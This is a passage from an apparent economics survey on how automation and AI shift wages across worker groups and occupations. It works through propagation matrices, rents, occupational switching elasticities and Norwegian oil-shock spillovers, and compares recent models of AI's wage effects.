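Suppose there are three groups with equal total earnings: younger high-school graduates, older high-school graduates and college graduates. When the pay of one high-school group rises by 1 percent, the other's share of tasks grows by 1 percent. The same response between either high-school group and the college graduates is only 0.1 percent. With λ at 0.5, the value Acemoglu and colleagues use, the elasticity of substitution is 3.5 between the two high-school groups and 0.8 between either of them and the college graduates.

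Now machines take over 10 percent of the younger workers' tasks, while total output stays the same. If groups could not compete for tasks, the younger workers' pay would fall by 10 / 0.5, or 20 percent, and nobody else's would change. With competition, we can work out the result in rounds:

1. For each 1 percent cut in the younger workers' pay, employers want 0.5 percent more of their work in the tasks they still do, and give them 1.1 percent more tasks. Keeping all of them employed therefore takes a pay cut of 10 / 1.6, or about 6.3 percent.
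2. Those extra tasks came from the other two groups, whose pay falls by 3.9 percent (older workers) and 0.9 percent (college graduates).
3. Because these competitors are now cheaper, they win some tasks back, and the younger workers' pay falls by another 2.5 percent. This sets off further rounds, each smaller than the last.

In the end, pay falls by 10.7 percent for the younger workers, 6.8 percent for the older ones and 2.5 percent for college graduates. The rounds are only a method of calculation, since the model has no time dimension.

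The *propagation matrix* contains these end results for every possible shock. If N is a table of the responses n, with each group's loss of tasks from a 1 percent rise in its own wage as a negative number on the diagonal, the matrix is (λ·I − N)^(−1), where I is the identity matrix. For the example, it gives the following percentage falls in pay:

| Whose pay falls | Younger high-school group loses 1% of tasks | Older high-school group loses 1% of tasks | College graduates lose 1% of tasks |
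|---|---|---|---|
| Younger high-school graduates | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Older high-school graduates | 0.68 | 1.07 | 0.25 |
| College graduates | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove several properties that hold for any such matrix. A group's pay responds to its own shock by at most 1/λ, which is 2 here, so competition can only reduce the effect. The largest number in each column is on the diagonal, so a shock never hurts another group more than the one it hits directly. Each row adds up to 1/λ if only workers compete for tasks, and to less if they can also win tasks back from machines. The effects between two groups are symmetric after adjusting for each group's total earnings. If college graduates earned three times as much in total as younger high-school graduates, a 1 percent loss of the college group's tasks would affect the younger group's pay three times as much as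 a 1 percent loss of the younger group's tasks would affect the college group's pay.

The same matrix describes how changes in labor supply affect relative wages. When a group grows by 1 percent, relative wages change exactly as if the group had lost 1 percent of its tasks. Immigration can therefore lower the pay of native workers who are close substitutes for the immigrants. The nested models of Katz and Murphy and of Card and Lemieux are special cases in which a few nests determine all the numbers in the matrix.

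In this model, automation lowers a group's real pay only if the task losses fall mainly on that group, the group can't easily take tasks from groups that lost fewer, and the machines save little money. If all groups were almost perfect substitutes, every group's pay would change by the same percentage, and since automation raises average pay in a competitive market, everyone would gain.

### Estimates for 500 groups

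For 500 groups the matrix has 250,000 entries, far too many to estimate one by one. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that groups compete within 96 job categories, which combine 16 industries with six broad occupations. A group faces more competition from another if it earns much of its income in a category where the other group receives a large share of the pay. On top of this overlap, competition may be stronger between groups that are similar in one of two ways:

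- Job similarity compares how two groups spread across the 96 categories in the 1980 census.
- Education-and-age similarity compares the wages that a regression predicts for two groups from their education and age in 1980.

The estimates come from wage changes between 1980 and 2016. If a group's pay fell by more than its own task losses can explain, and the groups it competes with also lost tasks, the extra fall counts as an effect of competition. This inference is valid only if task losses are unrelated to any other shocks to pay, including shocks to competing groups.

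| Form of competition | Estimate when included alone | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all groups in a job category | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Stronger with similar jobs | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Stronger with similar education and age | 0.80 | 0.22 |

When Acemoglu and colleagues include all three forms and require that no estimate be negative, education and age keeps its estimate of 0.80 and the other two are zero. Similar jobs may still matter, because each form works well by itself and all three already account for how much groups overlap across job categories.

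The measure of education and age treats groups as similar if they have similar predicted wages, so a 25-year-old with a college degree can count as close to a 50-year-old without one. Teulings's single ranking of workers has the same problem. The 96 job categories reduce this problem here, since people who earn the same but work in different industries and occupations compete little.

The estimated elasticity of substitution averages 2 between college graduates and people with a postgraduate degree, but only 0.95 between college graduates and people who did not finish high school. Groups further apart in education are thus less substitutable, as are more distant occupations in DIDES models. On average, a 1 percent loss of tasks lowers a group's own pay by 0.84 percent, and the other entries in the group's row add up to about 1. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a group bears about 45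 percent of its own shock and that competition shifts the rest to other groups.

They then use the matrix to calculate how automation changed real pay between 1980 and 2016:

| Education | With competition for tasks | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | −8.1% | −16.2% |
| High school | −4.3% | −10.1% |
| College | +17.6% | |
| Postgraduate | +22.9% | |

By this calculation, automation accounts for 55 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups, but it raised average pay by only 4.4 percent. New tasks account for another 9 percent of the differences. The benefits of new tasks spread through the same matrix, because workers who gain them become more expensive and give up some of their old tasks to other groups.

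### How the estimates depend on the method

An earlier version of the matrix differs in which similarities matter. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, estimated the end results of competition directly, whereas the later work estimates the first-round responses n and calculates the end results from them. They also assumed that every group bears the same share of its own shock. They found significant spillovers between groups with similar occupations, between groups in similar industries and between people of similar age and education. The two versions use the same 500 groups and the same years, so the evidence that groups compete is firmer than the evidence on what makes them close competitors. (The numbers in the 2022 matrix also leave out the factor 1/λ, so with λ at 0.5 they need doubling before a comparison.)

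In the 2022 estimates, direct task losses alone would explain 94 percent of the changes in the wage structure. Competition spreads the losses across groups, which reduces this share to about half. White men aged 26 to 35 with a high-school education would have lost 13.3 percent of their real pay without competition, but lost 5.5 percent with it. Hispanic women aged 36 to 45 who had not finished high school would have gained 2.6 percent without competition, but lost 3.3 percent with it, because they compete with people who lost many tasks to machines, even though they lost few themselves.

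A regression that ignores competition for tasks can miss spillovers to groups with little exposure to the shock. Acemoglu and Restrepo's regression on task losses explains 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the wage structure, compared with the 94 percent for direct losses. They attribute the difference to spillovers that the regression partly captures.

### The incidence puzzle

So far, each group's hours have been fixed. If people work less when their pay falls, with an elasticity of ε, the formulas resemble the first section's formulas for a single occupation, with λ in place of σ and ε in place of θ. A 1 percent loss of tasks then lowers pay by at most 1/(λ + ε) percent and hours by at most ε/(λ + ε) percent, since competition between groups makes both effects smaller.

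With λ and ε both at 0.5, a 10 percent loss of tasks can lower pay by at most 10 percent and hours by at most 5 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues' estimates vary with the control variables, but center on larger losses of about 12.5 percent for pay and 14 percent for hours. The figures of 12 and 8.2 percent in the first section come from one version of these regressions and also exceed the limits. Acemoglu and colleagues call this discrepancy the *incidence puzzle*.

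No other elasticities would make the model fit the central estimates. In the model, the fall in hours divided by the fall in pay equals ε, so the estimates imply an ε of about 1.1. But they also imply that λ + ε is 0.8, which would make λ about −0.3, and an elasticity between tasks can't be negative. A lower λ or ε could account for the fall in pay, but the estimated fall in hours would still be too large for the model, in which hours never fall by more than the share of tasks lost.

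The number of educated workers grew rapidly after 1980, which should have lowered their relative pay. Their relative pay rose instead, so demand must have shifted toward them by much more than the wage changes alone suggest. Acemoglu and colleagues use the propagation matrix to calculate the total shift and find that automation explains 14.5 percent of it, while about 82 percent remains unexplained. This result depends on the estimated elasticities. If groups were closer substitutes, the extra educated workers would have lowered relative pay by less, and a smaller shift in demand would explain the rise.

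Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that both puzzles arise because the model assumes competitive labor markets.

### Jobs that pay rents

A job pays a *rent* if it pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere, for instance because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer who pays extra to keep people motivated. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds such jobs to the task model. Suppose a job pays $20 an hour, the worker could earn $15 elsewhere, and a machine does the same work for $18. The employer saves $2 an hour by automating, but the economy as a whole loses $3 because it spends $18 on a machine to free up labor worth $15 in other jobs.

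Employers save the most by automating jobs that pay high rents, so displaced workers lose their rents on top of any fall in the general wage for people like them. For a group that loses a share δ of its tasks, where the jobs in question pay a fraction r more than the group's average, the additional fall in average pay is

r · δ

Acemoglu and Restrepo put r at about 0.35, so a group that loses 10 percent of its tasks loses another 3.5 percent of its pay in this way.

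When machines take a group's well-paid jobs, the group bears the whole loss of rents itself, however closely it competes with other groups. A worker who moves from a $20 job to a $15 job loses $5 in rent but costs the new employer as much as anyone else in the group, so the move doesn't help the group take tasks from others. That would happen only if the $15 wage itself fell.

The evidence comes partly from differences in pay within groups. If automation mainly removes jobs with rents, pay should fall most in the upper part of an exposed group's wage distribution, but not necessarily at the very top, where some jobs can't be automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo find the largest falls between the 70th and 95th percentiles. If automation had raised the demand for skill at every level, inequality within these groups would have grown instead.

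Acemoglu and Restrepo also check directly whether exposed groups moved out of high-rent jobs, using four measures of a job's rent. Pay differences between industries and occupations give an r of 0.39, and the pay that workers lose after being laid off gives 0.20. Quit rates, which should be low in high-rent jobs, give 0.28 or 0.45, depending on whether people quit for another job or for unemployment. Pay differences can reflect ability as well as rents, which can also affect the quit-rate estimates because Acemoglu and Restrepo use pay differences to convert quit rates into rents. Only the layoff estimate compares the same person before and after, and it is the lowest of the four, so an r of 0.35 may be somewhat high.

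In the full model, automation explains 52 percent of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980. Lower demand for the labor of groups that lose tasks accounts for 42 percentage points and lost rents for the other 10. Lost rents also cancel 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. An earlier version, *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2023), attributed 44 points to the effects automation would have in a competitive labor market and 16 to lost rents, and found that automation had slightly reduced productivity on balance.

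Rents could solve the pay part of the incidence puzzle. Adding 3.5 percent to the limit of 10 percent gives 13.5 percent, just above the measured 12.5 percent, although competition between groups would reduce the 10 percent. The fall in hours is harder to explain. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that when jobs pay rents, people may work fewer hours than they would choose at the going wage. But the 2025 model of rents assumes that everyone stays employed, so it doesn't test this idea.

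### Groups or occupations?

Fan's occupation-based model and the task model for groups both make similar workers closer substitutes, but they describe different adjustments. In Fan's model, workers choose among occupations, and the distance between occupations depends on the mix of skills they require. The task model instead has employers choose among groups of workers, with distance based on the workers' education, age and current jobs. A welder who becomes a machinist after welders' pay falls changes occupation but stays in the same demographic group, so the group's average wage already includes what displaced members earn in their new jobs.

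Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition for tasks more than halves the losses of high-school graduates, whereas Fan finds that workers in clusters of similar, heavily automated occupations lose more than a uniform model predicts. They seem to disagree about who benefits from competition mainly because they use different benchmarks. Acemoglu and colleagues start from an economy in which no group can take tasks from another, so any competition reduces the losses of the group hit by automation. Fan starts from an economy in which workers can move equally easily between all occupations, so limiting their moves to similar jobs increases their losses if those jobs are shrinking too.

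The three-group example can show both results. The column for equal competition sets every response n to 0.4, the average of the three pairs.

| Wage change when machines take 10% of tasks from | No competition | Equal competition | Stronger between similar groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger high-school graduates only: their own pay | −20.0% | −10.6% | −10.7% |
| Both high-school groups: their own pay | −20.0% | −15.3% | −17.5% |
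| Both high-school groups: college graduates' pay | 0 | −9.4% | −5.0% |

When only the younger workers lose tasks, their loss is about the same whether competition is equal or depends on similarity. When both high-school groups lose tasks, neither can gain much from the other, and their loss is larger when competition depends on similarity than when it is equal, though still smaller than with no competition.

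Acemoglu and colleagues' results suggest that such clustering was important in the United States. In their calculation without competition, higher output alone raised pay by about 40 percent, but high-school graduates still lost 10.1 percent overall, so lost tasks must have lowered their pay by about 50 points. With competition, the same reasoning gives about 41 points. Competition would have cut this part of the loss by more than half for a typical group that was the only one to lose tasks. It cut it by only about a fifth for high-school graduates, because many of their closest competitors lost tasks too.

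Each approach leaves out a form of distance that the other includes. In Fan's model, employers can substitute between any two occupations equally easily, so similar occupations affect each other only when workers move between them. In the task model, everyone in a group has the same relative strengths. A 30-year-old welder with a high-school education is as well suited to any other task as a 30-year-old cook of the same education, gender, race and birthplace, and loses only a rent by changing occupation. The model can therefore show the average loss among high-school graduates, but not the additional loss to a welder whose skills are worth little in a kitchen.

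## What do workers' moves and wage spillovers show?

Employment records can show where workers go when their occupation shrinks and which other workers' pay falls with theirs. The uniform, nested and distance-based models make different predictions about both, and about whether two occupations that lose the same share of tasks suffer the same loss of pay.

| What to observe | Uniform | Nested | Distance-based |
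|---|---|---|---|
| Where displaced workers go | To all occupations, in proportion to size | Mainly to other occupations in their nest | Mainly to similar occupations, and less often the greater the distance |
| Whose wages fall besides theirs | Everyone's, by the same percentage | Those in the same nest fall most, and all others fall equally | Those in the most similar occupations fall most, and the effect fades with distance |
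| Whether equal shocks have unequal effects | No | Yes, depending on how much the rest of the nest loses | Yes, depending on how much similar occupations lose |

These predictions assume, as Fan does, that employers can substitute equally easily between any two occupations.

### Elasticities from German job changes

Böhm and colleagues calculate the elasticities between 120 German occupations from workers' job changes, so they don't need a measure of skills. In their model, each worker starts in one occupation and decides whether to stay based on pay, a personal preference for each job and a switching cost that differs between pairs of occupations. If many bookkeepers become accountants, the model implies that many more were close to doing so and that a small raise for accountants would attract them.

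When pay in occupation 2 rises by 1 percent, employment in occupation 1 changes by

−φ · [sum over all starting occupations of π · f₁ · f₂] / π₁

percent. Here π is the starting occupation's share of employment, f₁ and f₂ are the shares of its workers who are in occupations 1 and 2 five years later, and φ measures how strongly people respond to pay. (Böhm and colleagues write θ for φ, but it equals the reallocation elasticity θ only if switching is free.)

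Suppose bookkeepers and accountants each make up 1 percent of workers. After five years, 70 percent of each group are still in their occupation and 10 percent have moved to the other. With φ at 4.78, a 1 percent raise for accountants lowers bookkeeping employment by about 0.67 percent. If bookkeepers and welders exchanged only 1 percent of their workers, the same raise for welders would lower bookkeeping employment by about 0.07 percent.

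Böhm and colleagues used social security records for men aged 25 to 59 who worked full-time in West Germany. They measured the flows between occupations from 1975 to 1984 and used them to explain changes from 1985 to 2010. To estimate φ, they compared employment growth with the pay growth of people who stayed in their occupation. They used only the pay changes they could predict from each occupation's tasks around 1980, since demand later shifted from routine and manual work toward analytical work. This gives a φ of 4.78, with a standard error of 1.30. Using changes in how often workers switch between each pair of occupations instead gives 4.03, but with a standard error of 2.54.

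The table shows how strongly employment in an occupation responds to pay in that occupation. The last column shows the result of putting this response into the simple pass-through formula, with Böhm and colleagues' σ of 2.1 and without ripple effects.

| Occupation | Position in the ranking | Response to own pay | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, dentists, vets and pharmacists | Lowest | 0.35 | 0.86 |
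| Insurance specialists | 10th percentile | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| Plasterers | Median | 2.1 | 0.51 |
| Salespeople | 90th percentile | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| Nursery teachers and child nurses | Highest | 3.8 | 0.36 |

The median is less than half the 4.6 that Fan's estimates imply for a purely cognitive occupation in the earlier example. One likely reason is that the German flows cover only people who already had a job, while Fan's employment changes include new workers, who can choose an occupation more freely.

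Employment in an occupation responds very unevenly to pay in other occupations. If an average occupation's response were spread evenly over the 119 others, its employment would fall by about 0.02 percent when pay in any one of them rose by 1 percent. The median response is only about 0.005 percent. But a 1 percent raise for bricklayers lowers employment among carpenters and scaffolders by 0.7 percent, and a 1 percent raise for social work teachers and home wardens lowers employment among nursery teachers by 2.2 percent. In the uniform model, these responses would depend only on the size of the occupation that gets the raise.

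Böhm and colleagues checked the elasticities against information they had not used to calculate them. Occupations with stricter certification and regulation, more graduates and more analytical tasks are harder to substitute with others. Pairs of occupations with less similar tasks are also less substitutable, as distance-based models predict. The relationship with task distance is clearer in rankings than in levels, because a few pairs exchange far more workers than the rest.

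### Does pay in similar occupations matter?

Later employment growth provides another test of these elasticities. Each row of the table shows a regression of employment growth from 1985 to 2010 on pay growth, with one estimated slope.

| What explains employment growth | Estimated φ | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| The occupation's own pay, with the same response everywhere | 1.59 | 29.5% |
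| Its own pay, with a different response in each occupation | 1.81 | 31.0% |
| Its own pay and pay in all other occupations, with pairwise elasticities | 4.15 | 39.4% |

Accounting for which occupations are close to each other adds 8 percentage points to the share of variation explained, while accounting for differences in overall mobility, such as physicians being less mobile than salespeople, adds little. The improvement doesn't come from extra parameters, and the elasticities come from an earlier period than the changes they help to explain. About 60 percent of the variation remains unexplained. Fan publishes no comparable measure of fit. Böhm and colleagues' model predicts equal slopes for the average response to own pay, for differences in that response and for pay elsewhere. When they estimate the slopes separately, they get 4.09, 4.07 and 4.02.

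The estimate of φ more than doubles in the last row because pay tended to move together in similar occupations. If accountants' pay falls along with bookkeepers', a regression that omits accountants' pay makes bookkeepers look indifferent to pay, when in fact their closest alternative has become less attractive too. Böhm and colleagues find that the underlying demand shocks were also correlated among close substitutes. Fan finds the same clustering in American exposure scores, though the two studies cover different countries and measure closeness differently.

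Böhm and colleagues then work out which demand and supply shocks would exactly reproduce each occupation's pay and employment. With one elasticity for all occupations, the demand shocks account for 64 percent of the variation in employment growth. Letting the elasticities differ raises this to 85 percent, and adding supply shocks instead raises it to 86 percent. With both, the model accounts for all of the variation by construction. These percentages show how much unequal elasticities matter if the model is right, but they don't test the model, because Böhm and colleagues used it to infer the shocks.

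The same exercise shows how closeness affects pay. When elasticities differ only in how strongly each occupation responds overall, 1 point of extra employment growth goes with 0.37 points of extra pay growth. When pairs of occupations also differ in closeness, the figure is 0.45, so pay moves about a fifth more for a given change in employment. For example, demand for motor vehicle drivers fell along with demand for similar jobs, so drivers' pay dropped a lot while their share of employment hardly changed. Demand for assistants rose while similar jobs declined, and most of the adjustment was in employment.

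Böhm and colleagues also use the model to project the effects of automation after 2022, using flows from 2012 to 2021 and experts' ratings of which tasks current technology could replace. They scale the shocks to match the size of past ones, so the projection is about who adjusts and how. Machine operators have few good alternatives because similar jobs are automatable too, and their pay falls so far that some move to distant occupations such as driving and construction. Medical laboratory workers also face a large negative shock, but many can move into human medicine, where demand rises, and this supports the pay of those who stay. The projected gap in pay growth for each point of employment growth is 0.74 with pairwise elasticities and 0.52 with a single elasticity.

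### Fan's objection

Fan argues that the elasticities in Böhm and colleagues' model differ only because employment shares differ across occupations, not because some pairs are closer substitutes than others. If this refers to the size of occupations, it is incorrect. The response of employment in occupation 1 to pay in occupation 2 can also be written as

−φ · π₂ · (1 + C)

where C is high if the same starting occupations send unusually many workers to both. In the earlier example, C is about 13 for bookkeepers and accountants and about 0.4 for bookkeepers and welders, though all three occupations are equally large. If only size mattered, C would be zero for every pair and the model would be uniform. Physicians and nursery teachers would then respond to their own pay almost equally, whereas the estimated responses differ by a factor of more than ten.

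The objection is stronger if it refers to the shares of workers who move from one occupation to another. Personal preferences in this model are independent across jobs, so the independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds among people who start in the same occupation. For example, a raise for accountants attracts former bookkeepers from every other choice in proportion to how many of them make that choice. Böhm and colleagues in effect divide workers into 120 groups by previous occupation, whereas Burstein and colleagues used 30 demographic groups.

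This difference matters when two occupations use the same skills but exchange few workers because they have always paid the same. Böhm and colleagues' model wrongly treats them as distant, with a high switching cost, while Fan's treats them as close. Fan's model also treats occupations with similar skills as close when a licensing requirement limits moves between them, and in that case it is wrong.

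### Norwegian workers after the oil-price fall

The price of Brent crude oil fell by 44 percent between June and December 2014, for reasons that had little to do with Norway's labor market. Lorentzen (2026), in *Domino Effects*, studies how this shock affected people who worked outside the oil sector. By 2017, about 15 percent of those employed in the oil sector in 2013 had moved to other sectors, and few of them had moved to another part of the country.

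Workers choose sectors where pay is rising, so comparing sectors by how many oil workers arrived would be misleading. Lorentzen instead predicts arrivals from the size of the local oil sector and the share of each industry's workers nationwide who had once worked in oil. Comparing industries within the same area and year removes the effect of the general fall in local spending when oil incomes drop.

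Among people who stayed in their industry, those with average exposure earned 0.33 percent less by 2017 than those with none, and those at the 90th percentile earned 1.9 percent less. Exposed workers were also more likely to leave their industry or area, by 0.3 percentage points at average exposure and 2.3 points at the 90th percentile. Neither gap existed before 2014. So oil workers lowered pay most in the places and industries they were most likely to enter, while a uniform model predicts the same effect on everyone in a local labor market.

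To explain where people went, Lorentzen estimates a model with seven sectors in which workers' skills are correlated and each pair of sectors has its own switching cost. A cost of 1.63 means pay has to be 63 percent higher to make up for the move. The last column converts these costs into the odds that a worker moves rather than stays, as a percentage of the odds if switching were free.

| Sector | Skill correlation with oil | Switching cost | Odds of moving |
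|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 0.80 | 1.63 | 2% |
| Other services | 0.39 | 1.16 | 32% |
| Public sector | 0.31 | 1.43 | 6% |
| Scientific and technical work | 0.01 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Trade | −0.04 | 1.09 | 50% |
| Electricity, gas and construction | −0.05 | 1.00 | 100% |

By this estimate, finance rewards the skills most similar to those rewarded in oil but is the hardest sector to enter. Scientific and technical firms attract many oil workers despite a skill correlation near zero. Without switching costs, Lorentzen's model predicts far too many moves. Without skill correlations, it still predicts moves fairly well but no longer explains why people who earned a lot in one sector also earn a lot in the next. The results favor elasticities that differ between pairs but suggest that skills alone are a poor guide to which sectors workers can move to.

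This conclusion may not carry over to occupations. An engineer who leaves an oil company for an engineering consultancy changes sector but does much the same work, which could explain the low cost of entering technical firms. The estimates also come only from the area around the oil city of Stavanger, and many of the skill correlations are imprecise. For example, the correlation between oil and finance has a standard error of 0.22.

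Lorentzen also simulates a halving of the oil price. In industries that sell mainly within Norway, the fall in wages averages 6.2 percent of the fall in oil wages and reaches 32 percent in the worst case. Workers arriving from oil push others to move on, and in the median area these further moves amount to 63 percent of the net outflow from oil. If only oil workers could move, the average wage effect would be 11.4 percent instead of 6.2. Spillovers therefore depend both on how many newcomers arrive in a sector and on how easily the people already there can leave.

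### Clusters and bridges

In *Skill Heterogeneity and Aggregate Labor Market Dynamics*, Grigsby (2022) studies the recession of 2008–09, when employment collapsed but average wages rose. A model in which workers have different mixes of skills and can switch jobs freely reproduces both changes. In an earlier version of the paper, Grigsby explains that the shrinking industries all used similar skills, so many low-skill workers left the labor force instead of finding other jobs. This limited the downward pressure on pay elsewhere.

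This supports the prediction that a shock does more harm when it hits similar jobs together. It is weaker evidence about how substitution varies between individual occupations because, according to Fan, Grigsby has to combine occupations into 15 clusters to estimate the model from job changes.

Nests may work better if their boundaries are based on observed job changes. *What is a Labor Market?* (2023) sorts Brazilian workers and jobs into groups according to who takes which job. These groups predict later job changes better than traditional definitions of a labor market. This supports redrawing the nests, but the study doesn't estimate elasticities within and between the groups, so it doesn't show how much easier it is to move within a nest than between nests.

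Bocquet (2024), in *The Network Origin of Slow Labor Reallocation*, links French occupations into a network using experts' descriptions of skills rather than observed moves. The network has clusters of similar occupations connected by a few "bridge" occupations, such as logistics technician and sales assistant. Neither a list of nests nor a smooth measure of distance fully describes this structure. French administrative records show that people who pass through a bridge reach occupations with higher wages and lower unemployment.

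In Bocquet's model of how labor markets adjust to technology shocks, the chance of finding a job in a bridge occupation strongly affects how fast workers move between clusters. A displaced worker may be able to reach a distant occupation in two steps but not in one. Fan's cross-nested model also has occupations that belong to several groups, but its main version compares only the start and end of a long period, so it can't show whether a shortage of jobs in bridge occupations delays the workers who would move through them.

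### People whose occupation or industry shrank

Wages in an occupation don't show what happened to the people who left it. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed American telephone operators after AT&T introduced mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940. AT&T converted its exchanges city by city, so they could compare cities before and after the change. Later groups of young women were no less likely to work, because clerical and service jobs grew as operators' jobs disappeared. But ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work than similar women in cities without mechanical switching.

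*Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues) follows people whose 2007 occupation later shrank by at least a quarter. Their total earnings through 2024, relative to their starting pay, were 4.7 percent lower than those of comparable workers, or about four fifths of a year's earnings at constant pay over 17 years. They also worked 0.4 fewer years, but other personal characteristics explain most of this difference.

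Norwegian oil workers who lost their jobs fared worse. Garnache, Isaksen and Nareklishvili find losses of up to 10 percent in earnings and 5 percent in employment nine years later, especially among the less educated. Some of the lost earnings may have been rents, since oil workers in Lorentzen's data earned more than others of the same age, gender and education.

The loss in declining occupations is smaller partly because an occupation can shrink without many people losing their jobs. If older workers retire and fewer young people enter, mid-career workers may never have to move. A loss of 4.7 percent therefore doesn't show that moving was easy. Adão and colleagues found that among men after 1980, new workers adjusted more successfully than existing ones, and the same was true of the telephone operators.

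### What job changes can't show

Frequent moves between two occupations may be unrelated to workers' skills. In the German data, a 1 percent raise for physiotherapists, masseurs and non-medical practitioners lowers the number of medical receptionists by 1.2 percent, one of the highest elasticities. The two groups' tasks have little in common, but many of these people work in the same practices. If shared workplaces explain the moves, a shock that closes practices will eliminate both a worker's job and its apparent alternative.

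Two occupations concentrated in the same towns will also exchange many workers, even if other occupations suit those workers' skills better. A growing occupation with many vacancies recruits from everywhere, so it can look close to all the others. Böhm and colleagues get the same results with flows from 2000–2010 as with the earlier flows. This makes temporary vacancies a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out shared employers or locations, which can last for decades.

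The same wage change can also result from different combinations of task loss and worker elasticity. With σ at 1.34, an occupation's relative wage falls by 2 percent if it loses 6.5 percent of its tasks and its workers' elasticity is 1.9, or if it loses 12 percent and the elasticity is 4.6. Employment falls by about 4 percent in the first case and 9 percent in the second, so employment data can distinguish the two cases, provided nothing else has changed the supply of workers. Wages in a neighboring occupation are harder to interpret, because they may hold steady either when few displaced workers arrive or when the people already there can easily leave.

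A better test would need a shock whose size and timing are independent of what workers want. Suppose payroll software spreads to different regions in different years because of local tax rules, and employers record which tasks it takes over. Before it arrives, researchers measure how similar each other occupation's skills are to those of payroll clerks, how often it is found at the same employers, and how many vacancies it has nearby. They can then compare destinations that differ in only one of these respects. Skill distance matters if displaced clerks go mainly to jobs with similar skills, even at employers that never had payroll clerks, and it matters much less if they go mainly to dissimilar jobs at their old employers.

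To choose among the three structures, researchers would also need to compare regions where the software takes over only payroll work with regions where it takes over the same share of bookkeeping as well. A uniform model predicts that payroll clerks' pay falls equally far behind welders' in both. Nested and distance-based models predict that it falls further behind where bookkeepers lose tasks too. To distinguish nested from distance-based models, researchers could look at an occupation that combines office and sales skills. A nested model places it in either the office or the sales group, so a shock to the other group affects its pay no more than welders'. A distance-based model predicts that a shock to either group lowers its pay more than welders'.

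## Why do models of AI and wages disagree, and what do the data show so far?

Three models from 2026 make quite different predictions about how AI will affect wages. Carpena and Galle find that real wages rise by 3.5 to 4.8 percent in every occupation. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, find that workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average, while those in highly exposed occupations lose. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, find an average wage gain of 27.6 percent and much less inequality. The models differ in how easily workers can change occupation. They also differ in what AI does to a job and how much it saves, and these assumptions explain most of the disagreement.

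### Better machines and two nests

Carpena and Galle treat language models as an improvement in the machines that each occupation uses, and keep their routine and non-routine nests. They base the size of the improvement on an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, in which consultants with access to GPT-4 finished tasks 25.1 percent faster. For other occupations, they scale the gain in proportion to exposure, which here is roughly the share of tasks whose completion time a language model could halve. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models can do far more, so 25.1 percent may now be too low.

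Wages rise by less than output per worker, because part of the extra output comes from additional machines. In the CES formula, the wage measured in units of the occupation's own output rises by 1/m times the gain in output per worker. If m is 2, a 20 percent gain in output per worker raises this wage by about 10 percent.

Technicians gain the least, at 3.5 percent, and administrative workers gain 3.6 percent, although the paper's abstract ranks administrative services last. Mechanics and transport workers gain the most, at 4.8 percent. Language models can do little of their work, but these workers benefit from cheaper goods and services. The share of workers who are technicians falls by 2.5 percent, and the share in mechanics and transport grows by almost 1.5 percent.

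The paper's headline figure, an 8.7 percent rise in real income, comes from a version of the model that includes unemployment and lets workers choose their hours. Only about half of the rise comes from higher hourly pay, which increases 4.3 percent. The employment rate rises 2.6 percent and hours per worker rise 1.7 percent. Income rises 9.3 percent for people who didn't finish high school and 8.6 percent for those with a postgraduate degree.

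### Jobs whose tasks change

In Freund and Mann's model, every worker has a separate skill for each of 38 kinds of task, and a job bundles several of them. Automating one task frees time for the others, so the job starts to reward different skills. For a worker who stays, this changes the logarithm of the wage by

share of time in the automated task × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the automated task)

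where skills are also in logarithms and the average weights each remaining task by its share of time.

Suppose an office job consists of 20 percent record-keeping, 40 percent customer service, 10 percent scheduling and 30 percent writing. If software takes over record-keeping, the other shares grow to 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. A worker with a skill of 0.5 in record-keeping and zero in everything else loses 0.10, or about 10 percent of pay. A worker with a skill of 0.5 in customer service and zero in everything else gains 0.05, or about 5 percent, despite having the same job and the same exposure. The example leaves out changes in productivity and prices that affect everyone in the job equally. Hampole and colleagues also let workers shift time between tasks, but they assume that all workers start with the same skills.

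This is a distance-based structure, because people who are good at one job tend to be good at others that use the same tasks. Freund and Mann infer the skills from the wages and job histories of about 6,000 Americans between 1979 and 2018. Unlike Fan, they allow skills to be correlated across people. They estimate a correlation of 0.10 between analytical and social skills, which supports Fan's assumption that cognitive and interpersonal talents are independent, but earlier studies found correlations between 0.1 and 0.7.

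For the AI scenario, Freund and Mann automate part of each kind of task, using ratings of which detailed tasks language models could do entirely alone. They assume machines are just productive enough for every occupation to adopt them, so the savings are modest. At each level of pay, the average wage change is between about −1 and +3 percent, and low earners gain slightly more than high earners. The return to social skills rises and the return to analytical skills falls.

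Some workers stay in a highly exposed occupation even though their pay falls, because the jobs they would otherwise choose have also lost value to them. Fan finds the same problem with groups of similar occupations, but here it can affect one worker and not another in the same occupation.

Average pay in an occupation can hide these losses. In an earlier version of the paper, Freund and Mann (2025) simulated the full automation of processing and analyzing records. Average pay rose most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks. But the people who had worked in them before automation lost on average, and the increase came largely from newcomers with different skills. That version made changing occupation too easy, as only 18 percent of simulated workers stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63 percent in the data.

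### AI that makes work easier

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI can change a task in three ways. It can make everyone faster at the task (augmentation), take the task over (automation) or reduce the skill the task requires (simplification). Workers have five skills (manual, math, social, technical and verbal), and they learn by doing tasks that are somewhat too hard for them.

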